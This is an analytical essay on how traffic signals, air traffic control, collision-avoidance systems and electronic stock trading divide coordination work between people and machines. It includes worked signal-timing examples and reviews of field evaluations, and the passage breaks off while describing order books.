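# Delegating social coordination and regulation to automated systems: traffic control, algorithmic trading and the problem of oversight

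## Coordination, regulation and what it means to delegate them

Social coordination is the work of fitting people's actions together so that they do not collide, wait needlessly or miss each other. Machines now do much of this work. Traffic signals control who crosses a junction first, software helps air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and trading algorithms determine when to buy or sell and at what price. Delegating such work means giving a task to another person or a machine while keeping some power to set its terms, check it or take it back. The amount of the task handed over and the amount of power kept both vary widely.

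### Four ways to run a crossroads

At a crossroads without signs or lights, drivers rely on custom, such as letting whoever arrives first go first. Each driver watches the others, works out whose turn it is, and moves or waits, with nobody in charge and no automated system involved.

A police officer then stands in the middle. Drivers no longer need to judge each other's intentions, because the officer watches the traffic and decides who goes. The officer can also wave an ambulance through, or pull over a driver who ignores the signal. The drivers have handed over much of the work, but to a person rather than a machine.

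A fixed-time traffic light replaces the officer's hand signals. An engineer counted the traffic on some earlier day and wrote a timetable of red and green, which the equipment repeats. The machine only carries out the timetable. The engineer chose the timings, perhaps years ago, and nobody watches the current traffic, so the light will hold a queue at red even when the crossing road is empty.

At an adaptive traffic light, detectors register approaching vehicles, and software lengthens or shortens the green in response. The machine now also handles observation and the moment-to-moment choice. The engineer writes the rule for choosing and sets limits, such as a minimum green for pedestrians, and the city still has to decide whether buses, through traffic or pedestrians should come first.

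### Coordination problems

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, calls the difficulty at the crossroads a coordination problem. The economist Thomas Schelling placed games on a spectrum from pure conflict, where one player's gain is the other's loss, to pure coordination, where the players' interests coincide. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis identified what situations near the coordination end have in common. When a telephone call drops, both people want one of them to ring back while the other waits, but they hardly care which. Drivers on a two-lane road hardly care whether they keep left or right, provided the others do the same.

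Lewis defines a coordination problem as a situation in which shared interest outweighs conflict and there are at least two "proper coordination equilibria". An equilibrium is a combination of actions in which nobody could have done better by changing only their own. It is a coordination equilibrium if nobody would have been better off had any one other person acted differently either, and it is proper if each person strictly prefers it to anything they could have reached by switching alone. Lewis requires two because a single good combination usually leaves people little to guess about. Put simply, people in a coordination problem do better if their actions fit together, whichever fitting pattern they choose.

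Two drivers who meet at a crossroads face a coordination problem. Either could go first while the other waits. Each would like to go first but cares far more about avoiding a crash.

A signal that everyone can see makes coordination easier, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) shows. Two people want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Dining together is worth 2 to the one who gets the favourite and 1 to the other, and missing each other is worth nothing to either. If each chooses at random and privately, with odds that give neither a reason to change, they miss each other five times in nine and each gets 2/3 on average. If both follow a single coin toss, they always meet and each gets 3/2 on average. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. The encyclopedia gives the traffic signal as another example, with the light working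 like a coin that both drivers can see. As long as the cross traffic stops at red, a driver facing green gains by going and a driver facing red gains by staying put.

That "as long as" is crucial. Lewis shows that the worse a mistake would be, the more confident people need to be in each other. In one of his examples, trusting the other player has a payoff of 3 if the trust is justified and −26 if it is not, while caution has a payoff of 0 or 1. A sensible player should then trust only if more than 90 per cent sure of the other. Driving through a green light at speed is a similar choice with a much larger possible loss, so a signal that drivers obeyed only four times in five would be useless.

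### Where regulation begins

A driver in a hurry at night wants everybody else to stop at red but would rather not stop himself. His position resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two players who cooperate get 2 each, while one who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) classify such problems as cooperation rather than coordination, because the right action benefits the group but leaves the individual worse off. Telling people more clearly whose turn it is doesn't solve this problem. Somebody has to change what the defector stands to gain or make defection impossible.

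Regulation means setting a standard, observing behaviour against it and acting to bring behaviour into line. At a junction, the red light sets the standard, a camera or a police officer observes whether drivers stop, and fines are used to correct those who don't. The same light therefore solves a coordination problem for drivers who welcome the guidance and helps regulate those who don't.

Regulation leaves more room for dispute than coordination. In his foreword to Lewis's book, the philosopher W. V. Quine remarks that the red light could just as well have meant "go". Nobody loses by the choice of colour. But people who live on a side street may object to the length of the red, since giving the main road ten more seconds of green adds ten seconds to the wait in their street.

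Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against his own preferences as well as other people's and so invites reproach. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, and that a group could in principle keep a convention without ever punishing anyone. Traffic offers some support for both views, since most drivers stop at an empty junction with nobody watching, but cities still buy cameras to enforce the rules.

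Scholars of regulation describe its three parts as a control loop, like a thermostat's set temperature, thermometer and boiler switch. In the collection *Algorithmic Regulation* by Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken call the parts "directors", "detectors" and "effectors". Regulation can correct behaviour without penalties. IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging*, a commentary on the legal scholar Karen Yeung, describes her distinction between command and control, which attaches rewards or punishments to a rule such as a speed limit, and regulation by design, which builds the standard into the thing itself, such as a road with speed bumps.

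*Algorithmic regulation* (Yeung, 2018) gives the usual definition of the computerised version of the loop. It defines algorithmic regulation as the use of decision-making systems to manage risk or alter behaviour in some domain. These systems continually gather data from the domain and compute whether their own operation needs adjusting to reach a goal specified beforehand. A fixed-time traffic light does not meet this definition because it gathers no data, though an adaptive one comes close. The definition includes systems that only recommend a corrective action to a person as well as those that carry it out themselves.

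The definition is weakest in assuming that the goal is specified beforehand. Ulbricht and Yeung (2021), in a later essay also titled *Algorithmic regulation*, report an objection by Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede, who studied security systems that search passenger and banking records. In those systems, the aim of "security" was uncertain and shifted with use. Traffic engineers can usually say what they are trying to minimise, so the definition fits their work better than a border agency's.

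### Central coordinators and markets

Order can also arise without anyone issuing instructions. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) defines a "social machine" as any arrangement in which people and technical devices together perform a task that neither could easily do alone, and describes two ways of designing one. In a top-down design, such as an assembly line or a bureaucracy, participants carry out instructions. In a bottom-up design, such as an auction, participants pursue their own ends under constraints that make the combined result serve the purpose of the whole. For example, people bid on eBay because they want a camera, and their bids also help establish what cameras are worth.

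Air traffic control is top-down because controllers tell pilots to climb, turn or wait. A stock exchange is mostly bottom-up. Traders submit offers to buy and sell, and the exchange matches them using a live list called the order book. A rising price attracts sellers and deters buyers without anyone telling them what to do.

In traffic, automation therefore takes over parts of the coordinator's job, while in a market it takes over both the exchange's matching of orders and the participants' trading, with each firm running its own software for its own profit. Most trading algorithms are therefore not algorithmic regulation, which requires a regulatory purpose. Tsvetkova and colleagues class high-frequency trading, in which computers trade at very high speed, as competition, and note that designers typically build market algorithms to benefit the owner, without regard for the market's efficiency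 or stability. The market may still benefit from prices that adjust faster. But traders share only an interest in a working market and have opposing interests over every price, so whether their programs produce an orderly market depends heavily on the market's rules.

### The coordinating roles

The US Federal Aviation Administration defines automation, in a human factors standard (*Automation*, 2003), as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. "Function" is the useful word, because few jobs pass to a machine whole. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a task into four functions that designers can automate separately and to different degrees:

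- acquiring information
- analysing it
- choosing an action
- carrying the action out

At a crossroads with adaptive signals, detectors collect traffic data, software estimates the queues and chooses the signal timing, and the lights follow that timing. A designer could instead automate only part of this process, letting software estimate the queues while an operator chooses the timing.

These functions describe a task already under way, but someone must also decide what the task is for. Delegating a function can also create new work. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* gives the example of highly automated action, which may need a supervisor where a less automated arrangement would not. The supervisor has to check that the system is working and deal with what it cannot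 handle. With the first two functions joined under "observing", this gives six coordinating roles.

| Coordinating role | Police officer | Fixed-time light | Adaptive light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | City or police force | City | City |
| Observing (acquiring and analysing information) | Officer | Engineer, in advance | Detectors and software |
| Deciding | Officer | Engineer, in advance | Software, within the engineer's limits |
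| Acting | Officer | Lamps | Lamps |
| Monitoring | Officer's superiors | Maintenance staff | Control-room staff |
| Handling exceptions | Officer | Police or road crew | Control-room staff or police |

A human is in the loop if a machine cannot act until that person approves, and on the loop if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and may intervene. These terms describe formal powers, so we can infer little from them about how closely the person is following events. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley count accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as "out-of-the-loop" work, along with watching for critical events and deciding whether to intervene. In their usage, an operator can still be out of the loop in practice even if the machine needs the operator's approval to act.

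### Advice, tools and abdication

Delegation has three neighbours, and the borders are easiest to find by asking which roles have moved.

When a system only gives advice, a person still makes the decision. Risk flagging at national borders is harder to classify. Software searches passenger records and marks certain travellers for closer inspection by an officer. As Ulbricht and Yeung relate, Bellanova and de Goede place this between a recommendation and an automatic sanction, because the officer decides what happens next but the traveller already faces anxiety and delay. The case is easier to classify if choosing whom to inspect is separated from deciding what to do afterwards. If officers routinely inspect whomever the software marks, the first task has been delegated to the software, even though officers still perform the second.

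A tool such as a pair of binoculars leaves every role with its user. Two United Nations platforms, Haze Gazer and CycloMon, map haze pollution and cyclones to help people respond to them. Because the platforms neither recommend nor decide anything, Ulbricht and Yeung place them outside Yeung's original concept. Yet Fleur Johns and Caroline Compton, who studied the platforms, argue that merging commercial, scientific and humanitarian data in one display disperses responsibility so widely that accountability suffers. Users of such a map have handed over much of the observing, including the choice of what to look at, though this delegation is small and easy to overlook.

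Abdication means giving a task away with no remaining power to set its terms, check it or take it back. Few authorities do this formally. The harder case is a supervisor who still has the right to take over but has lost the ability. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people performed simulated control tasks, with the work divided between person and computer in different ways. Automating the execution of actions improved performance most, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people who had been removed from that part of the task recovered less well. A simulation with thirty people cannot show how fast skill fades in a real control room, but it gives a reason to ask whether people who can switch off an automated system could do its job afterwards.

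### Why traffic and trading

Traffic and trading are good cases for studying these questions because both have long histories. Cities have used electric traffic signals for more than a century, and exchanges have matched orders by computer for decades. Both also produce detailed records, such as radar tracks and time-stamped orders, which official bodies use to reconstruct serious failures and publish their findings. The two cases also differ in structure, since traffic control has a central coordinator whose users mostly want the same thing, while participants in a market mostly want different things.

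The published record over-represents failures, however. Investigators write about the day a system broke down, but seldom about the thousands of days when it ran without trouble or an operator fixed a small fault before anyone noticed.

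## How automated traffic control divides the work between people and machines

Road and air traffic control have both used automation for decades. On the roads, machines have taken over most of the deciding and acting, and on an ordinary day nobody in a city's traffic department decides when a particular light turns green. In the air, machines have mainly taken over observing and passing on information. Software supplies most of what an air traffic controller knows about her part of the sky, but she still decides when each aircraft there may climb, turn or descend.

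### Fixed-time signals

A signal engineer first sorts the movements at a junction into phases, groups that can safely have a green light together, such as northbound and southbound traffic. One full round of phases is a cycle. The engineer chooses the length of the cycle and each phase's share of the green, called the split. Where several junctions lie along one road, she also chooses the offset, the interval between the start of green at one junction and at the next, so that a group of cars can drive through without stopping.

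In a fixed-time system, a traffic engineer sets the signal timings in advance from historical traffic data, as *A Novel Decentralized Game-Theoretic Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller* explains. Cities usually store several plans and switch between them by time of day.

Choosing the cycle length means balancing two kinds of waste. Every change of phase costs a few seconds in which one stream stops, the junction clears and the next stream gets moving. Short cycles have many such changes in an hour. Long cycles have few, but drivers wait longer for their turn. The most widely used way to find the balance, according to the University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination*, is an equation that F. V. Webster of Britain's Road Research Laboratory published in 1958:

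C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

Here C is the cycle length, in seconds, that gives the least delay, and L is the total time lost to phase changes in one cycle. Y is the sum of one ratio from each phase. To calculate each ratio, the engineer takes the busiest approach or lane in that phase and divides its traffic flow by its saturation flow, the rate at which a standing queue would cross the stop line if the light stayed green.

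Suppose a junction has two phases and loses 8 seconds per cycle. A queue on either road discharges at 1,800 vehicles an hour, or one every two seconds. The main road brings 630 vehicles an hour, a ratio of 0.35, and the side road brings 540, a ratio of 0.30. Y is therefore 0.65, and

C = (1.5 × 8 + 5) / (1 − 0.65) = 17 / 0.35 ≈ 49 seconds

Subtracting the 8 lost seconds leaves about 41 seconds of green. The engineer divides these in proportion to the two ratios, which gives the main road about 22 seconds and the side road about 19. In practice she would use a 50-second cycle, since the University of Idaho recommends rounding up to the next multiple of five.

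The 1 − Y in the formula reflects a physical limit. With L seconds lost, traffic can move for only (C − L)/C of the cycle, and queues will grow unless that fraction is at least Y. The cycle must therefore last at least L/(1 − Y), which is 23 seconds in the example. Webster's formula gives a cycle about twice as long, which leaves room for cars that arrive in bunches. Both roads then use about 78 per cent of their capacity.

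Keeping that room requires much longer cycles as traffic grows. With the same 8 lost seconds, C rises to 85 seconds when Y is 0.80, to 170 at 0.90 and to 340 at 0.95, and at 1 the formula gives no result. *Optimal Cycle-Length Formulas for Intersections With or Without Transit Signal Priority* therefore describes the formula as a poor fit for junctions near or beyond saturation, and adds that it was never meant for signals that give priority to buses. Engineers usually cap the cycle at two or three minutes and accept that a queue will remain at the busiest times. The formula also counts vehicles, not passengers, so a full bus counts for no more than a car with one person in it.

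### Signals that respond to traffic

A vehicle-actuated signal uses detectors to sense traffic, such as wire loops under the road or cameras above it. The engineer sets a minimum and maximum length for each green, rather than a fixed one, and an allowed gap between vehicles, perhaps three seconds. The controller in the roadside cabinet then determines how long each green lasts, extending it for each car that crosses the detector. The Oregon Department of Transportation's *Oregon Smart Mobility Network Evaluation* (2025) lists the ways a green phase can end. A phase "gaps out" when no car has arrived within the allowed gap and "maxes out" when it reaches its maximum with cars still coming. A "force-off" ends the green to keep the junction in step with its neighbours, and the controller can skip a phase if nobody is waiting for it.

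Actuated control works well at a quiet junction, where it prevents waits at a red light with no cross traffic. On a busy road, most phases run to their maximum length, so the signal behaves much like a fixed-time one. Actuated control also can't account for traffic approaching from the next junction.

Adaptive systems adjust the cycle, splits and offsets together across a group of junctions. SCOOT, short for Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique, came out of British research in the 1970s. Its detectors lie well upstream of the stop line, so the software can predict when a group of cars will arrive and how long the queue will be. Shortly before each phase change, the software estimates whether making the change a few seconds earlier or later would reduce delays and stops, and shifts it if so. It also adjusts the offsets and the cycle length in small steps, but less often. SCATS, the Sydney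 Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, uses detectors at the stop line to measure how fully traffic used the last green, and adjusts the next cycle to match.

In both systems, engineers still set the shortest green, the longest cycle, the time for pedestrians to cross and the pause between conflicting greens. A separate device in the cabinet, known in America as a conflict monitor, monitors the lamps and switches the junction to flashing lights if two conflicting streams get green at the same time. The software can therefore make everyone wait if it optimises badly, but it can do little to cause a crash directly.

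The controller depends on its detectors. If one fails and registers a car that isn't there, the controller may give an empty road its full green in every cycle. Oregon's engineers look for such faults in automated records of each signal's performance, where very few detections in the rush hour, for example, suggest a broken detector. These records can also help an agency that has no adaptive system, because software monitors the signals and an engineer decides how to retime them. Safe Home Alabama's *Evaluating the Safety Effects of Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures 2026* (2026) describes this approach as "not a fully adaptive solution" but one that lets staff retime signals from field data in near real time.

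### Field evidence on adaptive signals

Evaluating adaptive signals is difficult because agencies tend to install them where traffic is worst, and traffic often improves after an unusually bad year anyway. Results also depend on what the new system replaced. The Federal Highway Administration's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies* (2013) describes an early American test in Mesa, Arizona, where engineers switched off the adaptive system for about 30 days and ran the signals on ordinary coordinated plans. Drivers with GPS recorded their travel times under both systems, and the Federal Highway Administration found no clear difference on average. A well-maintained fixed plan is hard to improve on, but many cities do not have one.

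Virginia's pilot from the same era went better. In *Evaluation of the Virginia Department of Transportation Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, Fontaine found that travel times along the corridors usually improved overall and that crashes at the adaptive intersections fell by 17 per cent. But delays on the side streets generally increased, so some of the time main-road drivers saved came from longer waits for people joining or crossing the main road.

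The most careful recent safety evaluation, Kitali's (2025) *Safety Evaluation of an Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, used crash records from 2011 to 2018 to compare 42 Florida intersections that received adaptive signals between 2013 and 2016 with 47 that did not. Crashes at the adaptive intersections fell by 39 per cent, from an average of 32.7 a year to 20.1, while crashes at the others rose slightly. Kitali attributed only part of this drop to the signals. She estimated how many crashes would have happened without them using an empirical Bayes method, which combines an intersection's own crash history with a prediction based on similar intersections. By that estimate, adaptive control reduced crashes by 5.2 per cent overall and rear-end crashes by 12.2 per cent.

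The gap between the 39 and 5.2 per cent figures shows how much the result depends on the method. Total crashes fell by about 16 per cent at intersections with more than 44,000 vehicles a day, but Kitali found no significant change below that volume. The 95 per cent interval for her 5.2 per cent figure, 4.5 to 5.8 per cent, looks too narrow. The adaptive intersections had roughly 2,600 crashes after installation, and a count of that size varies by about 2 per cent in either direction by chance alone, so the true range is probably several percentage points wide. A modest benefit on busy roads seems likely, but a general benefit is less certain.

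Evidence on delay is weaker than the headlines of recent evaluations suggest. In New Jersey, where a state control centre runs SCATS, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signal Control and AI-Driven Analytics at New Jersey’s Arterial Management Center* (2025) reports reductions of 10 to 30 per cent, but analysts used traffic simulation software to make the before-and-after comparison. Colorado Springs tested radar, laser and video sensors at two intersections, but the 15.8 to 23.7 per cent reduction in delay reported in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *In Colorado Springs, the Adaptive Traffic Management System* (2025) comes from a simulation of the control method. The field test measured only how well the sensors performed.

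Two other recent studies used real crash data but examined signal upgrades in general. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) reports that crashes fell by 20 to 30 per cent after the upgrades, but the state was also introducing variable speed limits and longer ramps in the same corridor. The Oregon Department of Transportation counted 62 crashes near 22 upgraded intersections on two highways in the year before the work and 58 in a year after it. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 83 per cent of the time.

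### Signals tuned by machine learning

Machine learning has entered signal control in two ways, which leave people with very different roles. Google's Green Light, already in use, advises engineers. It uses driving patterns in Google Maps to estimate how a city's signals currently run, then recommends changes, often to the coordination between neighbouring junctions. In Vancouver, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*, municipal engineers review and adjust each recommendation before deciding whether to put it into their existing system, so a person is in the loop for every change. Google then measures the effect.

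Google (2025) counted 114 intersections in Boston and 18 cities worldwide in Project Green Light, and claimed a "potential" to cut stops by up to 30 per cent. According to a footnote in Google's *Project Green Light's work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, the estimate is based on the company's own early before-and-after data from tests in 2022 and 2023. The 30 per cent figure is also a best case, so it gives little indication of the effect at a typical junction.

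Researchers are also developing controllers that would choose the signals themselves. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a program runs simulated signals, is scored after each choice on a measure such as total waiting time, and gradually favours the choices that score well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compared one such controller with well-tuned actuated signals at a single intersection. The controller reduced delay by 11 to 31 per cent, depending on the traffic movement, but its advantage shrank when traffic differed substantially from the pattern used in training. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) also found large gains over fixed-time and actuated control, again at one intersection and in simulation.

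In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a controller runs outside the conditions in which it was trained. They trained controllers in one simulator and ran them in another, which stood in for the street. The two simulators matched closely until the researchers changed something, such as sensor accuracy, driver behaviour or the rules on which phase may follow which. They did this in 33 settings, using ten road networks modelled on places in America, Germany and China.

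Every type of change made the controllers perform worse, and delay in carrying out commands did the most damage. The controllers chose a phase every 10 seconds, but real equipment may count down before changing the light, and the researchers tested delays of 20 to 60 seconds. By the time the light changed, the traffic that had prompted the choice had moved on. Delay was also the easiest problem to fix, by having the software predict the traffic at the time the command would take effect.

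No technique reliably fixed the other problems. One that helped with faulty sensors on one network could fail on another, and in some cases every technique that Al Rafi and colleagues tried made traffic worse than doing nothing. Their tests included no pedestrians or real streets, but they still give a city good reason to keep an engineer between a learned model and the traffic lights, at least until someone has run such controllers on ordinary roads for a long period and published the results.

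### How air traffic control works

Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, each managed by one controller or a small team. Controllers must maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft. At cruising height this is typically either five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two jets heading towards each other, each flying at 450 knots, would close a five-mile gap in 20 seconds, so controllers have to spot conflicts minutes ahead.

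Software makes this possible by keeping track of which aircraft is which. NATS (2026), the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, describes its core flight data system in a preliminary report on a failure in September 2026. The system holds the flight plans and gives each aircraft a four-digit code, known as a squawk. The aircraft transmits this code, and the system uses it to match the radar track to the right flight plan. Without that match, a controller would see only a moving dot and have to ask by radio which flight it was.

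When an airline files a plan for a flight from Manchester to Rome, the flight data system passes the details to the controllers along the route. The London Area Control centre, which handles about 6,500 flights on a typical September day, controls most flights above 24,500 feet over England and Wales. As the aircraft nears the edge of a sector, software sends its details and expected height to the next sector's controller, and the pilot changes radio frequency. Handover to a neighbouring centre, including one abroad, is usually automatic too. Controllers can arrange it by telephone instead, as they did during the outage of September 2026, but this takes so much of their time that NATS must then admit fewer aircraft.

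Other software predicts conflicts between aircraft. Planning tools compare the expected routes of aircraft up to about twenty minutes ahead, so that a controller can change a flight's altitude long before it comes close to another. A short-term conflict alert projects radar tracks forward by a minute or two and flashes a warning if two aircraft are about to get too close. It does not instruct the pilots, so the controller has to decide whether the warning is real, which aircraft should move and in which direction.

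Controllers can safely handle only so many aircraft at once, so NATS restricts how many may enter a sector or arrive at an airport. Operational staff decide on the restriction. In Europe, a central computer then works out how it affects each flight and assigns take-off times, normally in the order in which the flights had planned to reach the restricted area. A flight may therefore be held at the gate in Rome because of a restriction over London.

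The controller's remaining work is mostly making decisions. She chooses headings, altitudes and speeds, puts arriving aircraft in order and handles unforeseen events such as a thunderstorm or a sick passenger. She usually forms the plan herself from information that a machine has gathered, whereas an engineer who approves Green Light's recommendations starts from a machine's proposal.

Current American plans would not quickly change this. *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), an audit for Congress by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers a modernisation programme that the government announced in May 2025. The first phase, due by December 2028, renews communication, surveillance, weather, training and other systems. Much of this work is basic repair. By May 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper connections with fibre-optic cable.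 GAO had reported in 2024 that the FAA considered 105 of its 138 air traffic systems unsustainable or potentially unsustainable.

The second phase would develop new automation to track aircraft and optimise traffic, at an estimated cost of $10.2 billion excluding buildings. GAO found that the agency has set no start or finish date for it. Tracking is a form of observation, which software already does. Optimising could mean anything from giving controllers better advice on the order of arrivals to issuing instructions that they merely pass on. The division of work between controller and machine will depend on what the agency builds.

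### Collision avoidance on board

If separation fails and the controller does not act in time, a separate system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), takes over. It runs on board the aircraft and needs no equipment on the ground. About once a second it sends a radio query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with each aircraft's altitude. TCAS calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay before the reply, then divides that distance by their closing speed to estimate the time left until they would meet.

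When the time falls to between 20 and 48 seconds, depending on altitude, TCAS issues a traffic advisory so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft and prepare. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory with 15 to 35 seconds left. A synthetic voice tells the crew to climb or descend, and the instruments show how fast. The system commands only vertical manoeuvres because it can measure height far more accurately than direction. The two jets closing at 900 knots would still be almost nine miles apart if the warning came 35 seconds ahead.

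TCAS has to solve a coordination problem, because two aircraft on a collision course may still collide if both climb. When both aircraft carry the system, the first unit to choose a direction transmits its choice, and the other takes the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher identification number reverses. The number has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to climb, but the rule works because both units follow it.

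Pilots must obey a resolution advisory even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. Aviation authorities made this rule more explicit after the 2002 collision over Überlingen. A controller who learns of the advisory stops giving that aircraft instructions until the crew report that the conflict is over. For most of a flight, people make the decisions using information from machines, but in the seconds before a possible collision the system selects the manoeuvre and the crew fly it. On some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre while the crew monitor it.

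### Intersections without signals

In 2004 the computer scientists Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed a reservation system for road junctions that would automate more of the work than traffic signals or air traffic control do. If every car drove itself, junctions would need no lights, because cars could reserve their way across. An approaching car sends a message with its expected arrival time, speed, size and intended direction. A computer at the junction, called the intersection manager, treats the road surface as a grid of small squares and simulates the car's path across them. If no other car has reserved any of those squares for the same moments, the manager confirms the reservation. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car slows down and sends another, because it may not enter without a reservation.

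The gain comes from dividing time more finely. In the worked example, the signal loses 8 of every 49 seconds to phase changes, about a sixth of the cycle, and holds whole streams of traffic at red while others cross. A five-metre car travelling at 10 metres a second occupies any one point for only half a second. With reservations, cars from different directions can pass through gaps that human drivers would not risk using.

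Dresner and Stone's system handled requests in the order they arrived. In *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities*, Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues (2018) describe a version where auctions and market prices coordinate the cars, each represented by software that acts in its own passenger's interests. This makes the crossroads less top-down and more like a stock exchange. They also acknowledge that removing the human driver is a long-term goal.

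In air traffic control, a human controller can change the plan when something unexpected happens. A reservation system has no such controller, and no signal that people could follow if the radio link failed. Pedestrians, cyclists and drivers of older cars cannot send a booking request. Dresner and Stone suggested keeping a conventional light for human drivers, but much of the system's advantage disappears while such drivers remain common. People would still choose the priority rule and clear the road after a breakdown, while the machine would make all the decisions in between.

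### The work that automation created

Automation has also added jobs. In its evaluation, the Oregon Department of Transportation credits staff including traffic signal operations engineers, a signal operations specialist and a supervising engineer for "intelligent transportation systems". None of these jobs would be needed at a crossroads where a police officer directs traffic. Some of the work is repair, and the department measured how quickly crews found and fixed failed detectors.

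In a serious incident, NATS separates the new technical work from the old operational work. A "Bronze" team, mainly engineers, tries to fix the system, while a "Silver" team, mainly operational staff, keeps air traffic safe without it. NATS's licence from the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, obliges it to put safety first.

| Coordinating role | Roads with adaptive signals | Air traffic | Jobs that automation created or enlarged |
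|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Public authority: city or state road agency | Public authority: government and aviation regulator | Signal-timing engineer, who turns policy into limits for the software |
| Observing | Machine: detectors and prediction software | Machine: radar, flight data system and conflict alerts; operator: controller, by radio | Detector technician; flight data engineer |
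| Deciding | Machine, within limits set by an engineer | Operator: controller; machine: TCAS in the last half-minute | Engineer who reviews machine-recommended timings |
| Acting | Machine: lamps | Operator: pilot, sometimes through the autopilot | Maintenance technician for signal and cockpit equipment |
| Monitoring | Operator: control-room staff; engineer: signal performance | Operator: control-room supervisor; engineer: technical systems | Signal operations specialist; systems-monitoring engineer |
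| Handling exceptions | Operator: control-room staff or police; engineer: repairs | Operator: controller; engineer: repairs | Technical incident team |

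## How algorithmic trading divides the work between people and machines

Until the mid-2000s, each stock on the New York Stock Exchange had one person responsible for keeping its trading orderly. Machines now do most of that person's work, but no one has taken over the full responsibility.

### What people did on the trading floor

The Exchange assigned each share to a specialist, who stood at a post on the trading floor. Brokers took clients' orders in booths around the edge and walked to the post to trade. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) describes this work based on a visit in 2003, when the Exchange still handled about 78 per cent of trading in its listed shares.

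The specialist's most basic task was to match orders. In a call auction, he collected the orders of all the brokers at his post and looked for a single price at which buying and selling balanced. Everyone then traded at that price, so a bank with a huge order had no advantage over a small investor.

He also made sure the price moved in small steps. If sellers briefly outnumbered buyers, he bought shares with his firm's own money and sold them later. The Exchange's rules required this and forbade him to use his knowledge of incoming orders to trade ahead of customers.

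During a market panic, the specialist slowed trading down. One former specialist told Beunza and Millo that he would calm the crowd of sellers, let 100 shares trade at a lower price, ask who still wanted to sell and look for buyers in the meantime.

Finally, the specialist knew who was trading. Someone selling a million shares may have heard bad news, so buyers hold back unless they know something about the seller. Economists call this adverse selection. Specialists eased the problem by hinting at who was buying and selling. One told a broker that there was "lots of machine buying", that Morgan was selling and that Merrill was interested. The broker could then judge whether to trade now or come back later.

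The same position made cheating easy. In 2003, American regulators accused specialists of trading ahead of their customers, among other abuses. The specialist firms settled for $240 million, though a judge later overturned the convictions of leading specialists.

Exchange computers now match the orders. Trading firms' algorithms supply most of the buying and selling that keeps prices continuous, and automatic limits such as circuit breakers slow a falling market. Traders mostly no longer know who is dealing, because exchanges remove names from the data they send out. Private electronic venues known as dark pools now discreetly match some large orders.

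A federal rule, rather than its members' wishes, led the New York Stock Exchange to automate. Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005, required exchanges to make their displayed prices available for immediate trading. From 2007, the Exchange had to respond to orders within a second, while a call auction could take 30 seconds. London had already moved to an electronic order book in 1997. Beunza, MacKenzie and colleagues (2011), in *Impersonal efficiency and the dangers of a fully automated securities exchange*, trace the idea of automated trading to the economist Fischer Black, who proposed in 1971 that a central computer replace the specialists. They argue that regulators' distrust of powerful middlemen contributed as much to automation as the technology did.

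### The electronic order book

A trader who wants to buy or sell at a particular price sends a limit order, which waits in the order book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. A trader who wants to deal at once sends a market order, which takes the best price available. Suppose the book for a share looks like this, with three price levels on each side:

| Price | Shares offered for sale | Shares that buyers want |
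|---|---|---|
| $20.03 | 300 | |
| $20.02 | 100 (seller A), then 100 (seller B) | |
| $20.01 | 100 | |
| $20.00 | | 100 |
| $19.99 | | 200 |
| $19.98 | | 300 |

The highest bid is $20.00 and the lowest offer is $20.01. The gap between them, one cent, is the spread.

Now a market order arrives to buy 300 shares. The exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, fills it with 100 shares at $20.01 and 200 at $20.02, for a total of $6,005. The last trade was at $20.02, the lowest remaining offer is $20.03 and the spread has widened to three cents. The price has risen without anyone deciding to raise it. New offers may narrow the spread within a fraction of a second, or none may come.

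Most exchanges use price-time priority. Orders with the best price trade first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest trades first. If the market order had been for only 200 shares, seller A would have sold 100 at $20.02 and seller B would have sold nothing, even if B's order had arrived a millionth of a second after A's. B could get ahead of A by accepting a lower price, or by being faster, which wouldn't reduce what B receives for the shares.

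Firms therefore pay exchanges to house their computers in the same building as the matching engine. *How Algorithms Interact* (MacKenzie, 2019) found that the connecting cable is typically around 100 metres long. A signal crosses that length of optical fibre in about half a microsecond. From 1,000 kilometres away it would take about five milliseconds, 10,000 times as long.

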